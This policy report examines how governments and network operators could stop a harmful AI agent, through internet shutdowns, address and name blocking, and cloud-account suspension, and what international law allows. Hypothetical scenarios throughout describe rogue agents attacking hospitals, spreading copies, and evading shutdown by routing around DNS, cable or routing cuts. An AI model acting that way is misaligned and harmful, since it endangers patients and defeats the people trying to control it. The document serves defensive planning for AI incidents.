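Blocking traffic from a single country would have done little for Estonia, because the attack came from ordinary computers that hackers controlled in dozens of countries. An AI agent can change its apparent location even more easily. In the earlier example of an agent attacking a Kenyan hospital, the traffic comes from a rented server in Singapore, so blocking traffic from the United States would not stop it. But it would cut Kenya off from the developer in California and from many of the cloud services and software updates the hospital relies on.

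Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may also order states to interrupt communications with another state, wholly or in part. The United States and China each have a veto, so either can block such an order against itself.

### What shutdowns do

Governments and armed groups imposed at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now. The count includes blocks on social media and messaging platforms as well as cuts to general connectivity. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker, which uses its own criteria, listed 96 for roughly the same period. Both totals depend on researchers noticing a disruption and establishing that it was deliberate.

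War was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 coincided with protests or political instability, 12 with elections and 11 with school or university exams, when governments wanted to stop cheating. Governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests, and usually said those were to protect national security or public safety. A government that cut connections to stop an AI agent would give the same reasons, so people would have good reason to ask for evidence.

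Estimates of the economic cost vary widely. In early 2026, the Internet Society put the combined loss of GDP over twelve months at about $82.9 million. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, estimated $7.69 billion for 2024. The two estimates cover different periods and events and use different methods, so neither helps much in predicting the cost of a particular cut. Deloitte offered a simpler yardstick in a 2016 study for Facebook, estimating that a highly connected country loses about $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. That figure is old, and many economies have since become more dependent on the internet.

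People also lose medical help. When Congolese authorities cut the internet during an attack on Goma in January 2025, a UN humanitarian official said the response remained "severely hindered". An activist in Myanmar told Rosson and Anthonio that without a connection, villagers had to send someone by motorcycle over dangerous roads to fetch help for the sick.

Accidental outages show what a cut would do in a richer country. In July 2022 a faulty update brought down the Canadian carrier Rogers for about a day and affected more than 12 million customers. Debit payments failed across the country, and many people could not call the emergency services. In September 2025 hundreds of emergency calls failed during an outage at the Australian carrier Optus, and officials linked deaths to it. Neither outage took down the country's whole internet. A government planning a shutdown could protect some emergency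 lines, but only if it knew which of them depended on the networks it would switch off.

Cutting a country's connections can also disrupt service in neighbouring countries. The Central African Republic gets its internet through submarine cables that land in Cameroon, and it lost connections too when Cameroon's failed for much of 23 October 2025. The Cameroonian carriers blamed a problem at a cable landing station. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service came back so quickly. If a transit country cut its links to stop an AI system, its neighbours would need the notice that Article 35 requires, preferably before the cut.

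### When would a wide cut stop an AI system?

Cutting a country's connections works best against a system that runs entirely abroad and needs continuous contact with its targets. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were like this, because their models ran on the developer's servers. But disconnecting the victim's machines would have stopped them just as well. A national cut is better only if there are too many targets to disconnect one by one, or if nobody knows which machines are targets.

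A state also has to cut its connections early. If 100 copies of a harmful agent are already running inside the country and their number doubles every six hours, closing the international links would keep more copies from entering, but there would be 1,600 inside a day later. The government would have to disconnect domestic networks from each other as well, and even then the copies would remain on their machines and could start spreading again when service returned.

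Thailand's experience suggests that a capable target will adapt to a cutoff faster than the people living near it can. In 2025 the Thai authorities twice cut internet, telephone and electricity supplies to areas just across the border in Myanmar, where criminal groups ran large online fraud operations. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the criminals switched to Starlink satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. The residents had no such alternatives. People who want to keep an AI agent running can likewise install a satellite dish for it.

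The most detailed analysis of a much larger cut is Vermeer's (2025) RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world, or is about to. He then examines whether the United States could use any of three methods to shut down the global internet on short notice.

One option is to attack routing, the system networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. If all the largest carriers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all those carriers, and most are probably based outside the country. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

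Another option is to attack the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its thirteen root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this option more manageable, though still very difficult. Many networks keep copies of the root data, so most lookups might not fail until about a day after the attack. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed and work without names, which few people could do.

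The last option is to disconnect the physical network. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned, and networks meet at over a thousand exchange points. Disabling the ten or twenty busiest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still travel over private links and satellites.

Vermeer concludes that all three would be very hard to carry out and might fail against a capable AI. At best they would contain it. Somebody would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet. The cut would also disrupt finance, public safety, industrial control systems and the armed forces. He sees more promise in local, national and regional responses that governments and companies have planned together beforehand.

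Vermeer's desk study examines an extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up a network or cutting power to a data centre, so it does not show that a smaller cut would be useless. A government has far more control over its own carriers than over the world's, and Vermeer suggests that withdrawing the American carriers' routes might isolate the United States. His point about cleaning up still applies to a national cut.

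Developers face a similar problem. A powerful AI system has "no single plug to pull" because it runs across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore combining ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents, and shut down the resources they use. These methods depend on logs and access to the machines, so an affected state has a reason to keep its connection to the developer open.

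A wide cut would also interrupt the defence. Technicians normally use the internet to get software patches and lists of hostile addresses, and to reach colleagues abroad. If Australia had cut its foreign links in September 2026, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach would not have got through. A country could prepare by keeping satellite links for its response team and local copies of essential software, but a government that had done this could probably also disconnect the vulnerable systems individually.

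### One attack, two responses

Suppose that an AI agent run by a foreign company is deleting appointments from hospital booking systems in a country of 20 million people. Doctors have already missed several urgent cases, and the company has not answered phone calls. Nine-tenths of the deletions come from addresses the company uses for its agent service, and the rest come from rented servers that change every few hours. About 200,000 people in the country use the same service for ordinary work.

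The government could have network operators block the service, which would take two hours, or shut down the internet for two days while technicians repair the booking systems.

| Test | Service block | National shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Needs a law that allows officials to block a dangerous service | Needs a law that clearly allows a general cut, which fewer countries have |
| Legitimate aim | Protecting patients | Protecting patients |
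| Would it work? | Stops about 90% of the deletions within hours | Stops nearly all of them, unless the agent has left programs inside hospital networks |
| Is there a milder way? | Contacting the developer, which has failed so far | Yes, the service block |
| Who bears the cost? | 200,000 users lose one service | 20 million people lose payments, information and possibly emergency calls |

At Deloitte's rate, the shutdown would cost about $94 million. It would also stop patients from using the booking systems, much the same harm the agent was causing. Its only advantage is that it would stop the remaining tenth of the deletions, but the hospitals can do that themselves by taking their booking systems offline and using paper for two days. Together with the service block, this protects patients about as well as the shutdown would, so the shutdown fails the test of necessity and there is no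 need to weigh its cost against the number of lives at risk.

The government may block the service, but it should publish the order, tell the company and the source state what would end the block, and review it at least daily. If the company answers an hour later and shows that it has stopped the agent, the case for keeping 200,000 people cut off from the service becomes very weak, even if the repairs aren't finished.

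A general cut lasting a few hours could be lawful against a different attack, such as one in which the agent used an unknown flaw in millions of home routers to disable medical equipment in people's houses. The government could not disconnect the targets individually, and blocking known addresses might do almost nothing. Emergency calls would still have to work during the cut, and officials would have to review it every few hours. The cut would also have to leave a path open for the routers to download the repair.

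## What may and must network operators do?

When a government orders a service blocked, a private company nearly always carries out the order. Malaysia's regulator, for example, had internet providers block Grok. Operators can also act without an order. If a hosting company finds that a server it rents out is attacking a hospital, its contract with the customer usually allows it to cut the server off immediately.

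### How traffic passes between networks

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, which belong to internet providers, cloud companies, universities, banks and others. Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses and automatically announces to its neighbours which addresses they can reach through it. The neighbours pass this on, so a network in Nairobi can receive a route to a server in Singapore without dealing with the server's owner.

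Some neighbouring networks are peers, which exchange their own customers' traffic, usually for free. Many of them connect at exchange points, buildings where hundreds of networks plug into shared equipment. A smaller network also pays one or more larger ones, its upstream carriers, to reach the rest of the internet. Each operator decides whose announcements to accept and whose traffic to carry, without approval from any central office.

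When somebody types a name instead of an address, a computer called a resolver, often run by their internet provider, looks up the address. Resolvers rely on registries, which keep the official list of names under each ending, such as .com or .ke.

In the earlier example of an agent attacking a Kenyan hospital through a rented server in Singapore, the carriers in between can see both machines' addresses and how much traffic passes between them. They can stop all the traffic from that server, but encryption usually keeps them from picking out the harmful commands, as it does with a chatbot's answers.

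### The available measures

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Undoing it | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter an address | Minutes | The operator's own customers | Minutes, if somebody remembers to | Every other service at that address |
| Remove or redirect a name | Minutes at a resolver, up to a day or two at a registry | One resolver's users, or everyone if a registry does it | About as long as imposing it | Email and anything else that uses the name |
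| Discard traffic (blackholing) | Seconds to minutes | The network, plus any others that agree to do the same | Minutes | All ordinary traffic to or from the target |
| Stop exchanging traffic with a network (de-peering) | Minutes, though a contract may require notice | Traffic between the two networks | Hours to days | Connections for customers who have no other route |
| Suspend a cloud account | Minutes | Everything the customer runs with that company, worldwide | Hours, if the company has kept the data | The customer's harmless work |
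| Cancel an access key | Seconds to minutes | Whatever uses that key, worldwide | Minutes, with a new key | Other programs that share the key |

The times are estimates for an operator that has already decided to act. Deciding often takes longer.

Network operators usually blackhole traffic during a flood attack, which means they discard it. A bank whose website is under attack can ask its upstream carrier to discard everything sent to the site's address. This makes the website unreachable, as the attacker wanted, but keeps the bank's other systems working. An operator can also discard everything that comes from an attacking address.

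A routing mistake in one country can spread well beyond it. In February 2008 Pakistan ordered its internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The route was meant only for its own network, but it leaked to an upstream carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on. Much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours.

Even a filter that works as planned can affect people abroad if the network that applies it carries other countries' traffic. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) examined 332,742 routes to popular websites that passed through Chinese networks, and about 92% of them began outside China. This count doesn't measure how many people a filter would affect, and many networks would find other routes, but a carrier that filters traffic in transit should expect complaints from countries that did not request the filter.

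### How a few addresses took down thousands of sites

In late August 2022, Austrian internet providers acting on a court order blocked 11 IP addresses to cut off access to 14 websites that copyright holders had complained about. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites and lets many of them share an address. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable in Austria for two days, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022). Cloudflare had no warning and learned of the block from customers' complaints.

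Cloudflare has a commercial interest in opposing such blocks, but independent measurements in Spain found far more damage. In December 2024 a Barcelona court let LALIGA, the top Spanish football league, have internet providers block IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the nonprofit OONI, which tracks online censorship, covers January to June 2026. OONI compared volunteers' connections in Spain with connections from Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts from Spain failed and almost none from Frankfurt did. It then checked which of 9.2 million domain names pointed to the blocked addresses.

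During most matches, blocking between four and 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domain names. Over the whole period, the researchers found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 affected names. The names included several Amnesty International sites and the Australian Senate. They also included a British government site with cyber security advice and a registry from which engineers download software components, which shows that blocking can hinder the people repairing the damage.

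| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected domain names | Names per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's main network | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon's main network | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

The difference arises because Cloudflare and Squarespace, which hosts websites, put thousands of sites behind the same few addresses, while Amazon tends to give each customer its own. Counting domain names also exaggerates the harm to people, since most of these sites have few Spanish visitors. But OONI could test only some of the addresses, so the true number of blocked names may be higher.

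Blocking an address doesn't always cause this sort of damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) reports that almost half of the addresses on security companies' block lists hosted only one domain name. Cloudflare surveyed 255 million names and found that about 44% of addresses hosted only one, but a fifth of all the names could be reached through just ten addresses. An operator should therefore look up what else uses an address before blocking it. The check takes a minute or two and can't find everything, but it would have caught the Austrian mistake.

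The Spanish blocks generally ended soon after the match. Under Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, providers must block an address within 30 minutes, but most blocks stay in place indefinitely. Hosting companies often reassign addresses, so a block aimed at a pirate can later affect an unrelated user of the same address. In *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, Prado and his colleagues confirmed more than 500 blocked websites that had nothing to do with streaming. The typical affected site stayed blocked for months, and many owners didn't know. Some blocks hit mail servers and services that protect websites from flood attacks. An emergency block on an AI agent's address should expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it, because the agent will probably have left the address by then.

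### What an operator may do on its own

Most operators' powers come from their contracts with customers. Hosting and cloud companies' terms generally forbid customers to break into other people's computers and let the company suspend an account immediately if it threatens anyone's security. These terms usually apply whether or not the customer meant harm, so they suit a runaway agent better than criminal law does. Courts are reluctant to interfere with such suspensions. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler from its cloud with about a day's notice because Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service.

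Internet providers in the EU have less freedom. Under Article 3(3) of the 2015 open internet regulation, they must treat all traffic equally. They may block particular services only to comply with the law or an order, to deal with exceptional congestion, or to "preserve the integrity and security" of the network, of services provided over it and of users' equipment. Any block must be necessary and may last only as long as it is needed. The regulation covers companies that provide internet access, so it doesn't stop a cloud company from suspending a customer.

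*Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)* (Vytogiannni and Dekker, 2018) quotes at length from the EU telecoms regulators' guidelines, which list typical uses of the security exception. These uses include blocking addresses from which an actual attack is coming. Providers may also monitor traffic for threats continuously, as long as they block only when they find one. The regulators have since revised the guidelines, most recently in June 2022, according to RTR, the Austrian regulator's office. Jisc (2020), which runs the British universities' network, noted with approval that the 2020 version still listed hacking and flood attacks among the threats that justify action.

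An AI agent that is breaking into a customer's computers fits this exception well, because the regulation has no requirement about the attacker's intentions. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date doesn't threaten a network or device, so it falls outside the exception and a provider will generally need an order to block it.

The guideline by Vytogianni and Dekker, written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggests that a regulator weigh the risk, how far the measure reduces it, its side effects, and whether it is the usual remedy or a better one exists. Suppose an agent is attacking clinics from a single rented server. Blocking that server's address would easily pass this assessment. Blocking every address of the cloud company that owns the server would almost certainly fail, because it would stop little more of the attack and cut off thousands of other customers.

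Regulators enforce these limits. In August 2023 the Austrian telecoms commission found that a provider had breached Article 3(3) by blocking another address in August 2022 after a copyright holder's warning, because the block put unrelated sites at risk, TorrentFreak (2023) reports. The commission found no breach in blocks on individual names, and it said that only name blocks would be allowed in future copyright cases. Cullen International's *Austrian telecoms regulator decides against blocking of IP addresses* (2023) adds that the commission considered name blocks typically sufficient. That is true of a website people look up by name, but much less true of an agent, which can connect from an address that has no name.

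These rules may change. The European Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act, dated 21 January 2026, would amend the open internet regulation (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In late October the European Parliament was still working from its lead negotiator's report. Stecher (2026) criticised that report on behalf of the technology industry in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* for extending old telecoms duties to new companies.

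The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 3(3). In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. California still forbids providers to block lawful traffic but allows reasonable network management. Federal law also protects companies that in good faith block material they consider objectionable, and in 2009 an appeals court applied a related protection to a maker of security software. No court seems to have decided whether this protection covers cutting off an AI agent. In practice, an American provider has more room to act on a suspicion than a European one, and its customers have fewer ways to challenge a mistake.

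### What an operator must do

No general rule requires operators to look for harmful AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor traffic or stored material, and a company that only carries traffic is normally not liable for what passes through. A company that hosts material can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal activity and doesn't act quickly. A victim's message therefore gives a host a legal reason to act, because the host can no longer claim that it didn't know.

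The same act requires a hosting company that suspects a crime threatening somebody's life or safety to promptly inform the police or courts of the EU country concerned. An agent tampering with a hospital's records might trigger this duty, although a company could argue that an agent without a criminal behind it commits no crime. The duty doesn't extend to warning countries outside the EU.

Operators must also obey valid orders. RTR lists several kinds that providers in Austria can receive, including court orders in copyright cases and orders to protect consumers. EU product safety law also allows authorities, as a last resort, to have a website blocked to "eliminate a serious risk". The AI Act applies that law to AI systems, so it could be used to block a dangerous one, though it was designed for unsafe goods sold online.

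Deadlines for these orders vary. In July 2025 the French media regulator gave Cloudflare 72 hours to block access in France to 19 web addresses linked to sanctioned Russian media, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026). Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad* reports that Italy fined Cloudflare €14 million for not joining Piracy Shield, and that the company appealed in March 2026. Human rights law limits what governments may order, but an operator that receives an order at midnight cannot easily judge whether it is proportionate. When a customer complained about the football blocks, Vodafone replied that it was complying with a court ruling and that there was no effective way to prevent collateral damage (Insider Sport, 2026).

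The NIS2 directive covers most of the companies that matter in a live incident: telecoms carriers, exchange points, cloud companies, data centres, domain name services and registries. Foreign cloud and domain name companies that serve the EU must appoint a representative there. All covered companies must have procedures for handling incidents. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a final report due a month after the fuller notification. In the first warning, they must say whether the incident could affect other countries. They must also tell customers who may be exposed to a significant threat how to protect themselves.

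An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to other people. For cloud companies and some others, more detailed rules from 2024 set the loss threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. These rules also count suspected malicious access that could cause severe disruption, so an agent that gains access by accident may again be hard to classify.

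NIS2 mostly concerns the operator's own systems. If an agent breaks into a cloud company's control software, the company must report it. If the agent simply rents a server from the company and uses it to attack a clinic, the company's systems are working normally, so it probably has nothing to report. The directive lets national authorities give operators binding instructions, including to fix a security failing, but it does not plainly require a carrier to stop an attack that is only passing through its network.

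### When two governments disagree

An operator has to obey the governments that have power over it. A Kenyan order to shut down the rented server would not by itself bind a host in Singapore. The host could comply voluntarily under its own terms of service or wait for an order from a Singaporean court. A company with customers and property in both countries can't wait as easily.

An operator can usually comply with national rules that appear to conflict. Italy's blocking rules apply to resolvers and VPN companies "independently of where they are located", according to slides presented at the IETF, which writes internet standards. Cloudflare reports that a German court refused to order blocking through its public resolver. The company can satisfy both countries if it can tell Italian users from German ones. Governments may still object on trade grounds. In October 2025 Cloudflare complained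 to the US government that Spain's court orders were a trade barrier, according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*.

An operator faces a true conflict when one state requires what another forbids. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, a German carrier, ended the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch soon after the United States had restored sanctions on the bank. EU law forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that this ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply, and that a German court could annul the termination. But the German court also had to consider whether annulment would expose the carrier to disproportionate losses, a real possibility because its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. A foreign order is therefore not a complete excuse in the EU, though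 a court may consider the consequences of disobeying it.

A cloud company can often use technical means to satisfy conflicting orders about a running AI system. Suppose American officials tell the company to shut down a server at once, while an Irish court orders it to preserve the server as evidence. The company can disconnect the server from the network, copy its memory and disks, and then turn it off. It should tell both authorities what it is doing. If one government insists on disconnection and another insists that the service stay up, the company will have to choose which law to break unless the governments reach an agreement.

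### McColo and the limits of disconnection

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several large botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam and carry out attacks. Years of complaints about it had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the *Washington Post* showed McColo's two upstream carriers evidence of what it was hosting, and both disconnected it without a court order. One of them, Hurricane Electric, did so within an hour of looking into the matter, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. McColo went offline on 11 November.

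Spam fell around the world immediately because the infected computers had lost contact with the servers that controlled them. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, put the drop in attempted deliveries at about 60% in *Another one bytes the dust*. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, mostly because some companies counted spam only after their filters had removed the worst of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider checked a few customers' mail for non-existent addresses. Before the shutdown, it sometimes rejected 900,000 messages a day for those customers, compared with about 50,000 afterwards.

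The improvement was temporary. On 15 November McColo came back online for a few hours through a reseller that apparently didn't know about the disconnection, and the botnets started sending spam again. Some of the control servers soon began moving to Russia. Spamhaus also assumed that the disconnection had disrupted police investigations.

Two carriers could disconnect McColo because it depended on them and had little legitimate business to protect. A large cloud company connects to thousands of networks, so hardly any single carrier could isolate it, and none would want to. The case is a better precedent for a small host that ignores warnings about an agent on its servers. Even then, the carriers should ask for a copy of the evidence first and tell other carriers what they have done, so that the host can't reconnect elsewhere a few days later.

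### Conficker and the race to block names

The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. To send them instructions without relying on one fixed server, its creators had each infected machine calculate a list of 250 domain names every day and try to contact them. The creators could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave new instructions there.

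Researchers worked out the calculation and started registering the names first. They directed the names to their own computers, a technique called sinkholing, which let them count the infected machines as well as cut them off. A small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this effort grew into a working group of security companies, researchers, registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names. Registries blocked the names in advance, and ICANN dealt with the contract terms and fees that might have prevented them from doing so.

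The malware's creators responded in February 2009 with a version that chose from 50,000 domain names a day. It used 110 endings, up from five (such as .com and .org) in the first version, and registries in different countries ran many of them. Some national registries refused to block any names without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. The new version also let infected machines pass instructions directly to each other, without using domain names.

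iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group later judged its main success to be keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and its main failure to be not cleaning the infected machines. About seven million machines were still infected in October 2009. Piscitello found that contact lists were out of date and that the work depended on volunteers who might not be available next time. ICANN has since created a procedure that lets some registries ask for a quick contractual waiver during a security threat.

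Scattered copies of an AI agent could be a harder version of the same problem. A machine infected with Conficker was mostly idle if it couldn't reach the worm's author. Blocking the domain names a copied agent uses to make contact would cut it off from whoever launched it, but might not stop it if it runs its own model and already has a goal. Blocking would work better against agents that depend on a model on someone else's server.

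### Ukraine's requests in 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN on 28 February 2022 to revoke Russia's country-code domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which help resolvers find domain names. It also asked for the security certificates of sites under those domains to be revoked. It asked RIPE NCC, the registry that records who holds which IP addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses.

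Both refused. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, said it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*) and that its coordinating role existed to keep the internet working (Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*). RIPE NCC (2022) replied that it had no mandate, that it had to follow Dutch law and its members' policies, and that using the registry for political ends would harm trust in it everywhere. It also said that deleting the entries would probably have little immediate effect on Russian traffic, since operators make their own routing decisions, but would make it harder for operators to tell where traffic came from and decide what to block.

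The human rights group ARTICLE 19 considered ICANN's refusal consistent with international human rights law. Others thought neutrality helped the aggressor. Even before the refusals, *Russian aligned ASNs?* (Tulyev, 2022), a Ukrainian network's post to an engineers' mailing list, half-jokingly suggested that the EU sanction RIPE NCC until Russian networks lost their internet numbers. In March a group of engineers, researchers and politicians published a more careful proposal. They agreed that cutting off a whole country would hurt ordinary people, and suggested that network operators voluntarily block a short, jointly agreed list of military and propaganda addresses.

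Some carriers did act alone. Cogent and Lumen, two large American carriers, stopped serving Russian customers that March. Cogent said it was worried about attacks launched over its network. Russian networks lost capacity but still had other carriers.

The neutrality argument is strong against removing a country from the registries, and the practical objection strengthens it, but it is weaker against narrow measures. ICANN helped block tens of thousands of names during Conficker without anyone seriously accusing it of taking sides, because only the worm used those names. In an AI incident, a request to block particular names that agents are using would be similar. A request to cut off the source state would very likely be refused, as Ukraine's was, however serious the harm.

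### When the source is a developer's own cloud

Most of these measures work best on a target that nobody else needs, but many customers use an AI developer's cloud. Their agents may reach the internet through the same group of addresses, so an agent that is deleting records and one that is comparing train fares may look to a hospital's firewall as if they come from the same machine.

Suppose 40,000 customers' agents share 100 outgoing addresses, and one customer's agent is attacking. Blocking its current address would affect about 400 customers, and the agent might return from another address a minute later. Blocking all 100 addresses would affect all 40,000 customers. The developer can instead cancel the attacking customer's access key, which affects only that customer and works in every country at once. For an internal agent with no customer, like the one in the Medicare portal, the developer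 can end the run.

Blocking cloud networks is also unusually disruptive. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied how a censor might block volunteers' computers that help people get around censorship. Blocking consumer internet providers disrupted few websites, but the damage rose sharply once the block included major cloud networks such as Amazon's. A national block on an AI developer's cloud could easily cut off local businesses that rent space on the same cloud but have never used the developer's AI.

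Stopping the system at source is more precise only if the developer can find the right agent. OpenAI took twelve days to recognise the agents in the Hugging Face attack as its own, and a victim can't wait that long. Meanwhile, the hospital should filter the addresses at the edge of its own network, where a mistake affects only the hospital, and send them to the developer so it can search for the agent. An address may not be enough when thousands of customers share it, so the message should also give the exact time of each connection, with the time zone, and the port numbers, which distinguish one connection from another.

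If the developer doesn't answer, the next company to call is usually the cloud provider whose machines it rents. The provider may be able to cut off one group of servers, but it often can't see which customer's agent is running on which machine. It might have to suspend the developer's whole account, which would stop the attack but also the work of all the developer's other customers, and could erase the logs that show what the agent took. The provider and developer should agree beforehand on a way to disconnect agents from the internet while keeping the machines and their records intact.

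## May the affected state act on computers in another country?

If neither the developer nor its cloud provider responds, and filtering at home has not stopped the attack, the affected state might consider acting on computers abroad. Its police could log in to a server the agent has rented and shut the server down, or delete the agent's programs from infected computers. They could rarely reach the model itself, because most governments cannot break into a large developer's data centre in a few hours.

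Some people who plan for AI emergencies expect states to act on computers in other countries. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that dealing with a system that has entrenched itself around the world will require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". He does not examine when such a violation would be lawful.

### Is entering a foreign computer always a breach?

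In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. This prohibition plainly covers police officers who cross a border to seize a server, but governments disagree about whether it also covers officers who log in to the server from their own country.

| View | Held by | Deleting an agent's program from a foreign server |
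|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised entry by a state can breach sovereignty | France, Iran, the African Union | A breach, unless the state has a justification |
| It depends on the effects | Germany, the Netherlands | A breach if it causes enough damage or takes over a government function |
| Sovereignty is a principle, not a separate rule | United Kingdom | No breach in itself |

France holds that "any unauthorised penetration by a State" of French systems may breach its sovereignty, as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit. Iran's position covers private systems as well as public ones. Finland also treats sovereignty as a binding rule. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) groups the published positions into three models. The main division is between states that see sovereignty as only a principle and those that see it as something more.

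The Tallinn Manual's effects test is stricter than it appears, because it covers interference with government functions, such as law enforcement, as well as damage. The manual's example of a violation is a state taking over a botnet's control servers abroad, without the other state's consent, to collect evidence. A police operation against an AI agent's server could fail the test for the same reason, even if it damaged nothing.

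The Cyber Law Toolkit treats attribution to a state as a precondition for a breach of sovereignty, although scholars dispute whether private actors can commit one. If a private company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, then possibly no state has violated sovereignty, yet the hospital's government might violate it by acting against the agent on computers abroad. A careful government should therefore assume that it needs a justification, particularly if the other state takes the French view.

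The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the possible justifications. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law.

### Consent and police requests

Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to an act cannot complain about it afterwards, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. For example, an official's consent for foreign police to copy a server's disk does not cover wiping it. The consent must come from the state, so permission from the company that owns the server is not normally enough.

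Article 32 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime makes a narrow exception, letting police in one member state obtain data stored in another if somebody with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. The article does not mention deleting a program or stopping a machine.

About 80 states belong to the convention, including Australia, Japan and the United States but not China or Russia. Each must have a contact point that works around the clock, and police can ask another member to preserve data quickly while they prepare a full request. Preserving data saves the evidence but does not stop the agent. In 2014 the committee of states that oversees the convention found that replies to full requests normally took six to 24 months. A 2022 protocol gives the states that join it a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten somebody's life. The UN has its own cybercrime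 convention, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

These treaties also assume there is a crime. The Budapest Convention requires members to outlaw intentional access to a computer "without right", but a runaway agent may gain access that no person intended. A state could then refuse to search a server on the ground that there was no offence.

During a live incident, a phone call is more useful than a treaty request because a government can consent within minutes if the right official answers. The two sides can write down which machine the consent covers, what the foreign police may do to it and when they must stop.

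### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state end a breach of law, so it requires a prior breach by that state. When a private developer's agent causes harm, the source state's only likely breach is failing to take the reasonable steps against the harm that the duty of due diligence requires.

A government that denies this duty therefore cannot take countermeasures. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 06* lists Canada and the United Kingdom among the states that treat it as voluntary. If an American AI agent were attacking British hospitals, Britain could hardly accuse the United States of breaching a duty that Britain says does not exist. France could make that accusation in the same position, but the United States does not accept a general duty either, so it would probably regard the French response as the first breach.

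Where the duty exists, a state that has to prevent an event is in breach under Article 14 for as long as the event continues, so an affected state does not need to wait for the agent to finish.

The conditions are strict. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a guide from a Geneva security policy centre, separates those on substance from those on procedure. The main substantive ones are:

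- **Target and aim.** The measure must be directed at the responsible state and must aim to make it comply, so punishment is not allowed.
- **Proportionality.** Under Article 51, the measure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how grave the breach is and which rights are at stake.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the other state must be able to return to normal afterwards. Police should copy a server and suspend the agent's program, for example, instead of erasing the disk.
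- **Forbidden means.** A countermeasure may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with embassies and their archives.

The affected state must also call on the other state to meet its obligations, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Article 52 allows it to skip the announcement and the offer when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights but, as worded, still requires the initial call. Britain disputes that a state always has to give notice, and the Cyber Law Toolkit quotes one government's position that the scope of the requirement still needs defining. For an AI incident, the initial call takes almost no extra work, because the affected state can name the obligation it thinks the source state is failing to meet in the same message that asks it to stop the agent.

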